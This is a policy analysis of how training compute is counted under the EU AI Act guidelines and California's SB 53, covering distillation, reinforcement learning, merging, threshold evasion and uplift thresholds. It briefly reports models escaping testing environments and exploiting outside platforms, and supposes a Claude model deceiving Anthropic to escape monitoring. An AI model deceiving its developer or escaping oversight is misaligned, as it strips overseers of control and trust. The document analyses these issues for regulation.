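The Commission excludes computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. Heim and colleagues also exclude abandoned branches of development. They compare these to earlier research in the field, which also improves new models but isn't counted in anyone's total. Casper and colleagues disagree because excluding these branches would let a developer omit a substantial part of its work. They accept that it is unclear whether to count basic research that contributes to many models.

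The Commission's exclusion of experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded" is hard to reconcile with its rule that samples the developer generated and rejected count toward the total. The developer in the example might have produced its 12 trillion tokens in four batches of 3 trillion, each with a different method, and trained on the best batch. The total is then 1.14 × 10^25 if the other three batches are rejected samples and 9.6 × 10^24 if they are failed experiments. The guidelines contain no test for choosing between these two descriptions of the same computation.

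The exclusion also refers to "lessons learnt by humans". Software can run hundreds of small trials and pass the best settings straight to the main run, and on a literal reading the exclusion would not cover those trials. The consultation draft excluded this kind of search, called hyperparameter tuning, along with smaller test runs, but the final list doesn't mention tuning.

SB 53 refers to the "original training run" in the singular, which suggests that a model's total excludes abandoned runs. An abandoned run may still affect the company's status, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough run. A company that abandoned its only large run halfway could therefore qualify, even if that run doesn't count toward its next model's total.

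Proposals differ on whether computation used for safety work should count. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, because these only diagnose the model. Training a model to refuse criminal requests does count, because it changes the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done solely to reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor, so that the count does not discourage such work. Heim and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety techniques often improve capabilities too. The amounts are usually small. Heim and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B, of which safety training would be only a part, took about 1% as much computation as pretraining. An exemption would therefore rarely determine whether a model crosses a threshold,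 and it seems not worth the difficulty of separating safety work from capability work.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores the attempts. Producing the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of the computation.

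The ratio is usually less extreme for language models, but counting the attempts can still determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the example run uses no synthetic data, and the model generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts, of which the developer uses 1 trillion to update the parameters. The updates take 0.6 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10^24. Generating the attempts takes another 0.8 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^25.

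The Commission's annex does not mention these attempts. They clearly contribute to the model's capabilities and are also a form of private synthetic data, so the higher figure seems right. The Commission excludes the training of reward models, which learn to score answers, but does not address the computation used to run them. If the grader in the example had 100 billion parameters and processed all 4 trillion tokens, grading would add 0.8 × 10^24 operations.

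Heim and colleagues would count the attempts. They distinguish between data that any model could use and data that depend on the current state of the model in training, which lose much of their value elsewhere. They would also count running a fixed grader, but not training it. But they suggest exempting minor activities that together make up less than 20% of the total from detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks for them. Reinforcement learning makes up 13% of the 1.04 × 10^25 operations in the example, so a developer could use that exemption to leave it out and report a total below the threshold.

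SB 53 includes computing "for" reinforcement learning. The word "for" is broad enough to cover the model's attempts and their grading, and perhaps also the training of the reward model, which the Commission leaves out. Nobody has published guidance on what the word covers. The question mattered less when legislators first chose compute thresholds. In 2024, Heim wrote that including fine-tuning would change the total only slightly. In 2025, Heim and colleagues cited an estimate that DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

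### The teacher in distillation

Much more computation can go uncounted when a model is distilled. Suppose a developer spent 5 × 10^25 operations training a 500-billion-parameter teacher, and this teacher, instead of the smaller generator, wrote 3 trillion of the example model's training tokens. The Commission counts the 3 × 10^24 operations that produced the text but excludes the teacher's training, so the student's total is 1.2 × 10^25. Including the teacher's training would make it 6.2 × 10^25.

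The student crosses the threshold here only because running the teacher takes so much computation. A mixture-of-experts teacher that used 37 billion parameters per token, like DeepSeek-V3, would add about 0.2 × 10^24 operations. The student's total would then be 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold, however much computation had gone into training the teacher.

Casper and colleagues call the failure to count a teacher model's training the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training R1. They credited the Commission's consultation draft with counting the teacher's training, but the final guidelines do not count it.

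One reason to exclude the teacher's training compute is that the teacher often belongs to another company, which may not have disclosed the figure. Heim and colleagues say that no one can reliably estimate how much the computation spent on an auxiliary model improves the model that learns from it. Adding the two totals can also count the same work twice. For example, DeepSeek built R1, the teacher, on the base model of V3, the student, so R1's total already included most of V3's. Still, these are reasons to calculate the total more carefully. Leaving out the teacher's training altogether makes a student look less capable than it probably is.

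The guidelines do not settle whether the exclusion applies when a company distils its own large model into a small one. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the original model, and it names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the small model is a version of the large one, it inherits the large model's status whatever its own total. If it is a separate model, the exclusion applies and it may fall below the threshold.

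SB 53 does not mention distillation. A student model has its own original training run, and in ordinary language its developer has not modified the teacher. So a student trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would seem to be below California's threshold, even if its teacher was trained with 10^27.

### Merged models

Developers can also combine the parameters of several trained models into one, for example by averaging them. The Commission counts the computation used to train all the combined parameters, and it applies the same rule when a developer starts a new model from existing ones. But it does not explain how to count computation when the merged models were developed from the same earlier model.

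Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, makes two copies, specialises each with another 2.5 × 10^24, and merges them. Adding the two copies' totals gives 1.7 × 10^25, but this counts the base model's training twice. Heim and colleagues recommend counting it once, which gives 1.1 × 10^25. They are surely right, since the company performed those operations only once. Either way, the merged model is above the threshold, though each copy was below it at 8.5 × 10^24.

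If a company builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models that each took 10^25 operations, Heim and colleagues would use the largest single total, 10^25, rather than the sum of 10^26. The sum may overstate what the merged model can do, because merging tends to bring diminishing returns. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a company could exploit this method to hide computation. The Commission's rule avoids that problem by counting all the parts.

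California's statute refers to one original run and one preceding model. A court would have to decide whether a merged model has one "original" run or several.

### Continued training of an old model

Under the Commission's approach, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and everything the company later does to the model counts as development of the same model, even after release. If a company released a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning a year later, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold.

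The draft would have treated a company's modification of its own model as a new model if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^24 operations and significantly changed the systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that later work by the original company now never creates a new model. With a single running total, companies can't restart the count by renaming each update.

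The recital refers to activities "prior to deployment", so a company could argue that training after release comes too late to count. The guidelines treat the updated version and the released one as the same model, which weakens the reply that the company has not yet deployed the updated version. It is also unclear whether the systemic-risk duties apply to the older version, if it remains on sale, when the new one crosses the threshold.

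SB 53 leads to a similar running total because it counts "any subsequent" fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Further pretraining would be included only if it counted as another "material" modification. A company that makes many small updates of this kind could argue that none is material by itself. The statute also leaves each large developer to describe in its own safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new transparency report.

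### The one-third rule for other companies' models

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained. The Commission does not want every such company to take on a full set of duties, so it asks whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses a ratio. The modifier becomes the provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a model, if:

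computation used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

For an original model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission made the threshold relative to the original model's computation because processing the same additional data takes more computation in a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore be stricter for those who modify larger models, even if they made the same change.

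If the original model is not a systemic-risk model, the new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the new provider takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

A modifier often does not know how much computation went into the original. If it also cannot estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold:

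- for a systemic-risk original, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- for any other general-purpose original, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The fallback can be far stricter than the main rule. For the example model, a modifier that knows the original figure can use 3 × 10^24 operations before it becomes a provider, but for one that cannot find it out, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^22, 90 times lower. If the original is a systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, knowing the original figure raises the threshold from 3.3 × 10^24 to 10^26. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure or make even a rough estimate. Orrick advises original providers to consider what their licences should require of companies that modify their models.

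The consultation draft included another test, which the final guidelines dropped. If the original model's compute was below 10^25 and the modifier knew or should have known the figure, the draft added the modification's compute to it. If the sum exceeded 10^25, the modifier became responsible for a systemic-risk model. The industry submission opposed this test because a small company could cross the threshold with a trivial change to a model just below it, and so might avoid making minor safety improvements. The submission also objected that modifiers would often lack the original figure, since original providers would disclose it only to regulators.

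Those are fair objections, but removing the test left a gap. If another company adds 2 × 10^24 operations to the example model, the modification takes 22% of the computation used for the original, so that company does not become the provider. The original company did not do the work and has no reason to count it. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but apparently nobody has to notify the Commission, though the original company would have had to if it had made the same change.

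Repeated modifications widen the gap. The guidelines refer to "the modification" and do not specify whether a company must add up a series of them. Four rounds that each use 10% of the original model's compute total 40%, which exceeds the one-third threshold only if the rounds are counted together. When several companies modify a model in turn, it is also unclear which version counts as the original. If four companies successively modify the example model, each using 30% of the compute behind the version it received, the last version will have taken 2.6 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the original figure, without any company exceeding a third. The Commission could still intervene, because the ratio is only an indication and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. But a company planning its fourth round of fine-tuning can't tell in advance whether the Commission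 will do so.

California has no equivalent ratio. If a company adds 10^24 operations to an open model of 2 × 10^26, the resulting model's total, including the original run, is above 10^26. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computation that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the natural reading, the company has used only 10^24 and has no duties. One could argue instead that the company inherits the original run, because the statute includes that run in its count. The vetoed SB 1047 dealt with this case directly. Casper and colleagues note that it set a secondary threshold for further development of a model that was already covered.

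## Do compute thresholds still catch the models they were written for?

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with no more than 10^26 FLOP, including some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities". California's SB 53 applies only to models above that figure. A model that reached the frontier with less compute would fall outside the law even if its operations were counted exactly.

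### What Anthropic disclosed

The statement accompanied figures on how well Anthropic's models predict text. backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, quoted the company as adding that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training. This rules out the most obvious explanation, that Anthropic had counted only pretraining and left out a large amount of reinforcement learning.

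Anthropic did not give a compute total for any model or explain how it counted, so outsiders can't tell whether its figures include the generation of synthetic data. Distillation raises a similar problem. Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from a larger Anthropic model, Mythos 5. If so, a low total for Opus might leave out much of the computation behind its abilities.

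The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Nesov thought that Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10^26 operations, and perhaps Opus 5.5 had as well. A single training run above that threshold makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53, so Anthropic is probably still covered. But some duties depend on which model is involved. The deception clause in the definition of a critical safety incident applies only to a frontier model. If a Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations deceived Anthropic to escape monitoring, the clause would not apply, however much the deception increased catastrophic risk.

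In a statement that Willison (2025) recorded in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Some of its later models probably are. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. The 10^26 threshold therefore seems likely to catch the largest models but miss smaller ones that are nearly as capable, or that match the largest models of a year earlier.

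Nesov gave a hypothetical example of how a compute threshold can stop catching the models it was written for. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and newer training methods need only a third as much computation for the same result. A developer could now match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations. SB 53 applies only above that figure, so it would cover Fable 5.0 but not the new model.

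### The proposal to lower the line to 10^25

Anthropic had already proposed a lower threshold in June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for federal rules on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, if the developer also earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, and the government could block a dangerous release. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it had called 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that this threshold might miss some powerful models, and by June 2026 it presumably knew that several of its own were below 10^26 FLOP.

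A threshold of 10^25 operations would probably catch most of them. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 cost about $140 million. If Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Sonnet 3.7, that would have bought roughly 2 to 4 × 10^25 operations, putting even that model above the proposed threshold. This is a rough estimate, since Anthropic may have paid a different price and its budget may have covered other work.

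The lower threshold would still miss some capable models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were both trained with less compute than that. The threshold would also miss more capable models as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. Anthropic (2026) concedes in the full text of its proposal that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense then.

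David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, has objected that a 10^25 threshold could raise costs. That depends partly on whether the lower threshold also covers smaller companies, which Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exclude.

### California's two reviews

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the department to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify.

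Compute does well on early determination. It does less well on outside verification, as Nesov's fourfold revision of the Opus estimate showed.

The department's deadline for public input, 1 June 2026, fell before the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosure. The department can still consider both because it must also assess "recent evidence and developments", but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis.

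The California Government Operations Agency carried out a separate review at Governor Newsom's request, consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the proposals, which include state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors.

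The proposals in the governor's summary don't include a new compute threshold. The summary calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, this means the standards would apply to a start-up adapting a small model as well as to OpenAI, and that part of the law would not need a compute threshold. But the phrase may mean only the companies that SB 53 already covers.

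The governor's office presented the recommendations as a response to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The Hugging Face breach fits that description, and the proposal to widen incident reporting addresses it most directly. A lower compute threshold would not by itself have made the breach reportable, because the dispute was over the evaluation exclusion and the required harm or increase in risk.

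OpenAI also did not ask California to change the compute threshold. In August, the company asked for SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). Developers would then have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, blamed the narrowing of the law. But SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also used a threshold of 10^26.

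On 7 December 2026, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes the bill as carrying out the Government Operations Agency's recommendations and in some places going further, so the agency may not have recommended a lower threshold.

### Four ways to stay below a threshold

A capable model can also have a low training compute total for reasons other than better training methods. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four techniques that reduce training compute while preserving or improving capability. They wrote before SB 53 existed and tested the techniques against the US executive order and the EU AI Act.

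They consider a developer whose model is just below a threshold. Training a larger model from scratch would cross it, but if the law doesn't count fine-tuning, the developer can use it to improve the existing model and avoid the duties. In the three model families they compared, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training compute but still affected test scores considerably, particularly for narrow tasks.

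Fine-tuning usually changes general ability less. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it produces a statistically significant gain, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute, and they recommend counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15%. A statistically detectable gain may still be too small to affect risk, so there is little evidence that 15% is the right cutoff for safety. SB 53 and the European Commission's guidelines now count the original developer's own fine-tuning, so fine-tuning remains a way around the thresholds mainly when another company does it.

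Reusing existing models can save much more compute. Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos discuss kickstarting, in which a new model learns partly by imitating an older one early in training, and reincarnation, in which a new round of reinforcement learning starts from the results of an earlier one. They estimate that reuse can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold, could then match one trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25.

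They recommend that regulators take this saving into account. But a regulator cannot tell from "up to" ten which factor to apply. If it multiplied every reused model's total by ten, any such model above 10^24 operations would cross the EU threshold, even if it had learned little from its teachers. To apply a smaller factor, the regulator would need evidence of how much each model had gained, and regulators had hoped to avoid needing such evidence by counting operations.

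In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training, so the larger model doesn't have to learn everything again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. With a 76% reduction, a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 operations from scratch takes 9.6 × 10^24 and stays below the EU threshold. With a 20% reduction, the same 9.6 × 10^24 operations produce the equivalent of a 1.2 × 10^25 run. A regulator that knew only the final total could not distinguish these cases. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure such savings.

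The fourth technique moves computation from training to use. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and selects the best one. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual efficient amount of inference compute typically reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual amount reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 if a user paid for the extra inference.

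### Why inference compute is hard to add to the total

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider inference compute when they calculate thresholds. How much this adds depends on what the regulator counts. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so working through a problem with a million tokens takes about 2 × 10^17. Adding this to a training total of 10^24 operations raises the total by far less than a thousandth of a percent, even if the extra reasoning makes the model much more capable.

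Adding up the compute from all use causes the opposite problem. If the same model produced a trillion tokens a day for its users, it would perform 2 × 10^23 operations a day and reach the EU threshold of 10^25 in 50 days. A stronger model might never reach it if it had few users.

A more workable approach is to specify how much inference compute evaluators should allow when testing a model. In *AI #172*, Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that safety frameworks explicitly account for inference compute in their criteria for whether a model has crossed a threshold. Evaluators would estimate the model's capabilities at several inference budgets. If the largest budgets were too expensive to test, they could project from smaller ones and state the uncertainty.

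A company may release a mode that lets an existing model use far more computation on each answer without changing its parameters or total training compute. Mowshowitz argues that the company should publish a new safety assessment if the mode goes well beyond what the original assessment covered, but a training-compute threshold would not trigger one.

### Efficiency or threshold gaming?

All four techniques have ordinary commercial uses. Developers distil large models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they reuse old models because training from scratch is expensive. A company is gaming the threshold only if it makes such a choice in order to stay below it. A company that would have made the same choice without the law is not gaming it, even if its model ends up below the threshold.

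Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, then finds a method that gives the same result with 9 × 10^25. Switching to save money is ordinary efficiency, but it is gaming if the developer would rather have used the original method and switched to avoid SB 53. The resulting model could be identical in both cases, so an outsider would need planning documents or testimony from employees to tell them apart. The absence of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that no developer has gamed the threshold.

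There seems to be no publicly documented case of a developer keeping a model below a compute threshold to avoid a duty. Pistillo and Villalobos describe potential loopholes, but Anthropic's disclosure doesn't establish that the company used one. Anthropic has a financial reason to save compute. It has also campaigned for a lower threshold, which a company trying to keep its models out of the law would be unlikely to do.

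Whether a developer kept a model below 10^26 operations deliberately or through honest efficiency gains matters for penalties and for judging the company's conduct, but less for deciding where to set the threshold. A dangerous model is equally dangerous in either case. Regulators who targeted only deliberate avoidance would still miss most of the models that efficiency gains bring below the threshold.

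### Revenue tests

Legislators often combine a compute threshold with a financial test to spare small companies. SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A California Assembly analysis lists the increase from an earlier $100 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

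Affiliates are companies under common control. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year therefore qualifies as large if its parent earns $2 billion, even if the parent's business has nothing to do with AI. Without this provision, a company could avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. Minority investors are harder to classify because someone has to decide whether their stakes give them control.

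The revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test. A company with $50 billion in revenue is not a frontier developer if its largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations. A start-up that has trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer regardless of its revenue, so it must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework until its revenue is high enough.

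Revenue is also a poor guide to how much a company can spend on training. A company that has raised $5 billion from investors but has no revenue would not count as large, though it could afford many training runs above the compute threshold. A company whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. Anthropic's proposal addresses the first case with an alternative test of $1 billion in annual research and development spending.

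That proposal counts only AI revenue, so it would exempt a large retailer that trains one model for its own use, unless the retailer spent enough on AI research. Under this test, unlike one based on gross revenue, a company that uses AI to choose its advertisements would also have to decide how much of its advertising income counts. Anthropic's summary refers to "AI-related" revenue, which seems broader than the "AI-derived" revenue in the full text.

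| Rule or proposal | Compute test | Financial test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or fine-tuning cost above $10 million | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Gross revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, for the heavier duties only | California Department of Technology |
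| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research and development spending above $1 billion a year | Anthropic |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Pistillo and Villalobos |

Nobody has a reliable list of the companies that meet both of California's tests. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also claims that no current model reaches 10^26, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. If the claim were true, a company could be covered only because it had started a training run intended to exceed 10^26. Anthropic says that "most" of its models are at or below 10^26, which suggests that some are above it, so the estimate is more plausible than the claim.

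The financial tests are also relevant to the accusation that large AI companies support regulation to burden their competitors. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as replying that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to exemptions based on revenue or training cost. These exemptions are a reasonable answer to the accusation as it concerns start-ups, but they don't help a company that has just outgrown them and still has far fewer resources than Google.

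### Is compute still worth using as a filter?

Regulators use training compute as an approximation of how advanced a model is, as Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains, so supporters of compute thresholds do not need to show that it measures danger accurately. Pistillo and Villalobos call the thresholds simple and clean, though imprecise, and try to fix them. The case for keeping a compute threshold rests largely on Heim's point that developers can estimate training compute before training begins. That gives them time to prepare safeguards, whereas they can't test a model's capabilities until it exists.

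A compute threshold also spares most developers the expense of proving that their models are harmless. At the prices assumed above, a company would have to spend about $14 million on computation to reach even the lower threshold. Under a rule based only on capability, every developer might have to test its models for dangerous capabilities to learn whether the rule applied to it.

The argument against compute thresholds is that, though easy to apply, they can miss dangerous models. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom wrote that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", as KQED reported. SB 53 has the same weakness. In the statute's findings, available in AGORA, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation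 may then be necessary.

Falling compute requirements would also weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN cites a proposal called Plan A, which would let researchers publish better training methods because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. That reasoning fails if smaller clusters become sufficient. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement isn't enough to determine that amount, since a model can be at the frontier of general ability without being able to cause a catastrophe.

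An early draft of SB 1047 tried to keep a compute threshold while allowing for more efficient training. As quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", as judged by common benchmarks. This would have included a model that reached the same performance with a third of the computation. But no known model had crossed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so evaluators would have had to compare new models with one that did not exist. The legislature replaced the wording before it passed the bill.

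The EU's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in Rijo's 2026 summary of the rules, although the Commission can amend it as algorithms and hardware improve. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU threshold, but none was known to exceed California's.

The EU threshold is also only a presumption. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can establish by its own decision or by technical evidence such as benchmarks. The Commission can therefore designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, such as one trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. In California, the number is part of the definition of a frontier model, and no official can add a model that falls below it.

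## What does "meaningful uplift" mean, and can it be measured?

An efficient model that stays below every compute threshold can still cross a capability threshold in a company's safety framework. The chemical and biological weapons thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all depend on uplift over some baseline. None of the four companies gives a number for how much uplift would cross its threshold.

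### How four companies word the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaces the February 2025 framework, still starts from catastrophic outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) includes OpenAI's wording from its April 2025 update.

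| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | At which step | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | The whole path from design to use | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
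| OpenAI, High (Frontier Model Forum) | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Creating a known threat | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI, Critical (Frontier Model Forum) | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Developing a novel threat, or the full production cycle | "enable" |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Reference scenarios" | Enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
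| Meta, High | Low- to high-skilled groups, depending on the weapon | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Any of several threat scenarios | "substantially contribute" |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most exact of these. Its footnotes describe the team (for example, one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes), how many of the relevant specialists exist (hundreds) and the size of the catastrophe (comparable to COVID-19 or worse). Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern". Evaluators still have to judge whether a team with the model is as capable as a team with one of these specialists, and they can't easily test that in a trial because so few of the specialists exist.

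Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has become less precise. The version in force in May 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed that attackers had funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise. The current version specifies no baseline, budget or time. The older version also covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, whereas the current one covers help to create or obtain a weapon "and deploy" it. On a literal reading, a model that helped someone make a weapon but not deploy it would have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the current one.

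Google has dropped "significantly" and now refers to additional expected harm at "severe scale", which can still be read in two ways. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in a million, adding 0.1 expected deaths a year. If "severe scale" describes the attack, the model has crossed the threshold by making a severe attack more likely. It has not crossed the threshold if the phrase describes the increase in expected harm, because 0.1 deaths a year is not severe.

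Meta's baseline comes from its "net new" test, under which an outcome belongs in the framework only if nobody can currently bring it about without general-purpose AI. Meta doesn't explain in the framework whether it uses the same baseline to measure a model's contribution to an outcome. It also gives no figure for "substantially contribute", although it publishes figures for other things. A model that solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, stays in the lowest risk group. In biology, Meta gives an example in which a safeguarded model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in a test.

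The companies also disagree about who counts as a novice. A physics graduate has the "basic technical background" in Anthropic's threshold, but may not have the "relevant" background in OpenAI's. Meta's lowest tier includes people of low skill, who may have no technical background.

### The case for leaving it to judgement

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all four companies, says that "developers must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable. It says this makes companies' results harder to compare, and suggests that the industry try to agree on what "significant" means. The only full consensus it found was that developers should measure uplift for low-skilled people. It calls the choice of baseline an open question.

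The Forum also gives a reason for keeping some discretion, which is that one evaluation rarely settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends weighing several kinds of evidence together, though nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient. Anthropic likewise says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will be decisive. A numerical threshold based on one test could also be misleading if the test didn't closely resemble a real attack.

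These are good reasons not to base the decision on a single score, but they don't justify a threshold that omits the baseline or the kind of person it concerns. A company can state both and still use its judgement about the evidence.

### Absolute and relative uplift

Suppose researchers test a model on two tasks. On the harder task, 5% of people succeed without the model and 10% with it. On the easier task, the figures are 60% and 80%.

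| Task | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Easier | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.33 | 2.7 |

The model crosses the threshold only on the harder task if "significant" means that the success rate at least doubles, and only on the easier task if it means that the rate rises by at least ten percentage points. It crosses the threshold on both tasks if "significant" means that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) at least double. Researchers commonly use all three measures, and an honest evaluator could choose any of them.

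The difference in percentage points is usually the most useful measure for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of additional successes. If 100 people attempt each task, the model adds five successes on the harder task and 20 on the easier one. But if 1,000 novices attempt the harder task and only ten trained people attempt the easier one, the model adds 50 successes on the harder task and two on the easier one. A trial can't measure how many people would try, and a model might increase that number by making the task look possible.

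The ratio also has a ceiling. If 25% of people succeed without help, the ratio can't exceed four even if everyone succeeds with the model. No model could therefore reach a fivefold threshold on a task of that difficulty. On a much harder task, a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold but adds only four successes per thousand attempts.

### Why the baseline drifts

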